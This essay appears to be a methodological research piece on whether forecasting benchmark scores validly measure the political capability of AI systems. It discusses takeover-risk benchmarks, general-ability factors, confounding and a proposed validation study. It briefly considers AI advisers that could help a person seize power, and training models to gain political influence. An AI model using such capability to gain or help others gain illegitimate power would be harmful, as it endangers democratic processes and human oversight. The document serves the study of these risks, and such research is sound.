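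All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may be weaker among newer ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without news or market prices. On the questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who used the overall frequency of "yes" as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216.

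The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Some of the questions may have resolved before the newer models' training data ended, which should if anything have favoured them. Size did help among the weaker models, where the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 beat the 7-billion-parameter version by 0.024. But these results may be weak evidence about systems that can search for news.

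Forecasting may also depend on some parts of general ability more than others. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared models' predictions about new business ventures with how much money the ventures later raised. Accuracy had a significant positive relationship with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge and reasoning, but not with scores on tests of broad factual knowledge or programming. If an index of general ability consisted mostly of programming tests, forecasting could look like a separate skill when it actually depended on reasoning that the index did not measure.

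Bastani and colleagues offer forecasting as a proxy for general intelligence, so a high correlation between ForecastBench scores and general ability would support their use of the benchmark. TakeOverBench uses the scores as a specifically political measure. A high correlation would make that use harder to defend, because the scores would have to capture something beyond general ability.

### How much one factor explains

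TakeOverBench has nine separate gauges, but the abilities they measure may be related. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), many leaderboards rest on the naive assumption that each score measures an unrelated ability. Researchers can test this assumption with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for the differences between models' scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a more varied collection of benchmarks. The figure for human intelligence tests is usually 40–60%.

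Comparing models released years apart inflates these figures. Later models are better at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank a 2025 model above a 2020 one. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the main component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. This might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models.

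According to Epoch AI, the general factor may exist because one deep ability improves performance on everything, or because developers work separately on many unrelated abilities that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A weaker second component offers a little evidence for separate work, because it distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at computer tasks but not at advanced mathematics.

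If one general ability underlies most skills, political capability will usually rise with forecasting scores, but also with scores on almost any hard test. If developers improve each ability separately, a company could train a superb forecaster that is no better at politics. Forecasting would be most useful as a proxy if it shares with political skill some narrower ability, such as understanding people's motives, that mathematics and programming tests don't measure.

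Nobody can identify a specific ability for political strategy without first accounting for general ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, checked whether its creativity factor was distinct from general capability. Anyone who uses ForecastBench to measure political strategy should run the same check on its scores.

The general factor needs careful interpretation, because Kearns found that the dominant factor in results from a large public leaderboard seemed to mostly reflect the models' size. He proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which determine benchmark scores together with measurement error. This model predicted performance on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method that ignored measurement error.

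### A correlation without a link

Suppose researchers give many AI systems the same political position and measure how much each one influences people. Forecasting accuracy and influence correlate with general ability at 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. If forecasting and influence have no other connection, they will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Reporting only that figure could make forecasting look like a fairly good proxy for influence.

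A partial correlation shows how closely two quantities are related among systems with the same general ability. Let *a* be the correlation between forecasting and ability, *b* the correlation between influence and ability, and *c* the correlation between forecasting and influence. The partial correlation is then

(*c* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, both *ab* and the denominator happen to equal 0.48. General ability alone explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in influence.

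| Correlation between forecasting and influence (*c*) | Partial correlation | Variation in influence explained by ability and forecasting together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.70 | 0.46 | 49% |

In this example, the forecasting score explains only four percentage points more of the variance than general ability already does, despite the correlation of 0.60.

The calculation also assumes that researchers can measure general ability perfectly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use a simulation to show the effect of imperfect measurement. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days and correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough impressions of the heat reduces it only to 0.33, which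 could be mistaken for evidence that ice cream sales contribute to the deaths.

The same thing could happen with forecasting. If researchers used an ability measure that correlated only 0.85 with true general ability, they would find *a* = 0.68 and *b* = 0.51. The partial correlation would be 0.21 even though the true figure was zero. In a study of about 90 systems, that would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Testing more systems would make the researchers more confident of the false result, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but doesn't improve the ability measure.

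Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that allow for measurement error. These models work better if researchers measure general ability in several ways. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would be a reasonable starting point. Researchers would have to leave any forecasting benchmark out of the index, or they would be controlling for part of what they wanted to study.

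### Top systems with similar scores

Even if forecasting skill and influence are linked, the correlation between them could disappear among the best systems. The leading entries that the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish from superforecasters probably differ little from one another in forecasting skill, and a narrow range of skill shrinks the correlation. A narrow range of influence has the same effect among tournament volunteers.

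Luck makes this worse. Suppose forecasting skill correlates 0.6 with influence across all AI systems, the systems' true Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Systems in the study | Spread of true Brier scores | Share of score differences due to luck | Correlation researchers would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 0.03 | 10% | 0.57 |
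| Top systems only | 0.005 | 80% | 0.06 |

The correlation falls to 0.12 because the top systems have such similar skill, then to 0.06 because luck causes most of the remaining differences.

The forecasting scores of the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested differed by at most 0.009, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.01 in either direction. The models differed more on political questions, with scores from 0.165 to 0.219, but none answered more than 64 of those questions, so much of that spread may also be luck.

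Adding old models would increase the variation, but it would also bring back the effect of release date. Epoch AI makes this point about its own benchmark correlations, which tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates. In a study that included GPT-2 and a current model, forecasting, persuasion and poetry scores would probably all be correlated. Researchers need systems that vary a lot in forecasting skill but not much in general ability, and such systems are hard to find on a public leaderboard.

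### Search tools and ensembles

A developer can raise a forecasting score without changing the underlying model. The Forecasting Research Institute says that Cassi, whose system led the institute's leaderboard in July, had improved how the system gathers and organises information and connects to data sources. Bastani and colleagues expect that more capable models could also start looking up relevant prediction markets without being told to.

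An ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several models, scores better than its members do on average for a purely mathematical reason. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. For example, suppose three models give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117. The ensemble forecasts 70% and has a squared error of 0.09, although no model has learned anything from the others.

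Political decisions are harder to average than forecasts. If three models generate different plans, such as offering a coalition partner the finance ministry, calling an election and leaking a letter, there is no plan halfway between them. An ensemble could use a vote or select the best plan, but selecting well takes political judgement.

Search tools are a harder case because good information does make a political adviser more useful. The higher score they produce is misleading only if evaluators attribute it to the model alone or if it comes from copying other people's forecasts. A fair study would treat the model and its software as one system and give each system the same tools in every task, including the tests of general ability. Otherwise, the benefits of the tools would look like a special talent for forecasting.

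### A study that could test the proxy

A good validation study would test the same AI systems on several political tasks and pair each task with a non-political one in a similar format. This follows Campbell and Fiske's advice to vary both the trait and the method.

| Task | Political version | Non-political version | What researchers could build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Will the coalition collapse by June? | Will the river flood by June? | ForecastBench, with more political questions |
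| Causal forecasts | Would offering the minister a new post prevent her resignation? | Would a new dam prevent the flood? | The simulated worlds of ForecastBench-Sim, which so far has only demonstrations of causal questions |
| Games | Diplomacy against capable humans | A planning puzzle with no other players | Existing Diplomacy experiments |
| Persuasion | Changing the decision of a guarded negotiator | Teaching someone how a machine works | MindGames and the large persuasion trials |
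| Help to human teams | Advising a party in a mock parliament | Advising a team of engineers | Mock parliaments, with a scoring system designed for the study |

The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. Accuracy on political forecasts should predict results on the other political tasks after the researchers account for general ability. It should also predict those results better than accuracy on flood forecasts does, because otherwise the link may come from general skill at estimating probabilities. A formula that includes the political forecasting score should predict new systems' results on those tasks more accurately than a formula without it.

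The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk rewarded human participants for both accuracy and persuasive argument. An AI study could likewise collect data on both by having each system make a forecast and then try to convince a human team to act on it.

Helping human teams would be the closest of the five tasks to the danger Forethought describes, in which a powerful person uses an AI strategist. The researchers would give every team the same seats, money and information, and randomly assign an AI adviser to some of them. The difference in results between teams with and without an adviser would measure the adviser's contribution. If the only result were whether a team passed its bill, detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 teams with each adviser and as many without one. Scoring how much of each team's programme became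 law would take fewer teams.

The study could still be useful even though a mock parliament is an imperfect criterion. Cronbach and Meehl compare the problem to the invention of the thermometer. People first judged the thermometer by whether it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, which turned out to be much less reliable than the thermometer. Similarly, a rough test of political skill could help researchers find better tests.

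Finding enough AI systems to test may be a bigger problem than choosing the criterion. Researchers would need about 125 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.25, even with a perfect measure of general ability. Many of those would be versions of the same few models, so they would provide less information than 125 independent systems. Testing each one on people would also be very expensive.

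A cheaper design would vary forecasting skill deliberately. Researchers could make two copies of each of ten models, then train one copy on thousands of resolved political questions and the other on an equal amount of chemistry. Each pair would start with the same general ability, and the researchers could check that it stayed similar after training. If the better forecasters also negotiated and advised better, that would be much stronger evidence that forecasting scores add something to measures of general ability than a correlation across models on a leaderboard.

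A negative result would be harder to interpret. The training might teach a model to use base rates well, while differences in forecasting scores between ordinary models still came partly from how well they understood people. But the result would show that developers can raise forecasting scores without raising political capability. Companies already train and sell specialised forecasters, so evaluators would have good reason to distrust high scores from those systems as evidence of political capability.

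Forecasting tests raise few ethical problems, because nobody has to act on the answers. Games are also fairly safe if the players know that some of their opponents may be AI systems that lie. Persuasion experiments need more care, since a participant may leave with a changed opinion about a real issue and false information to support it. Using invented issues would avoid much of this risk, but would also remove the loyalties that make real politics difficult.

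The most realistic test would be to give AI advisers to some real election campaigns and not others. But the voters and rival candidates would not have agreed to take part, and the experiment could decide a close race. Offering the same help to both sides would be fairer, but would still interfere with the election. Researchers could not responsibly test whether an AI system helps someone carry out a coup, so evidence about the worst outcomes will have to come from simulations.

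Training the copies is risky because, if it works, it produces systems that are better at gaining political influence. The researchers could keep those copies on isolated computers and delete them afterwards, but anyone who read a detailed account of the training could try to repeat it.
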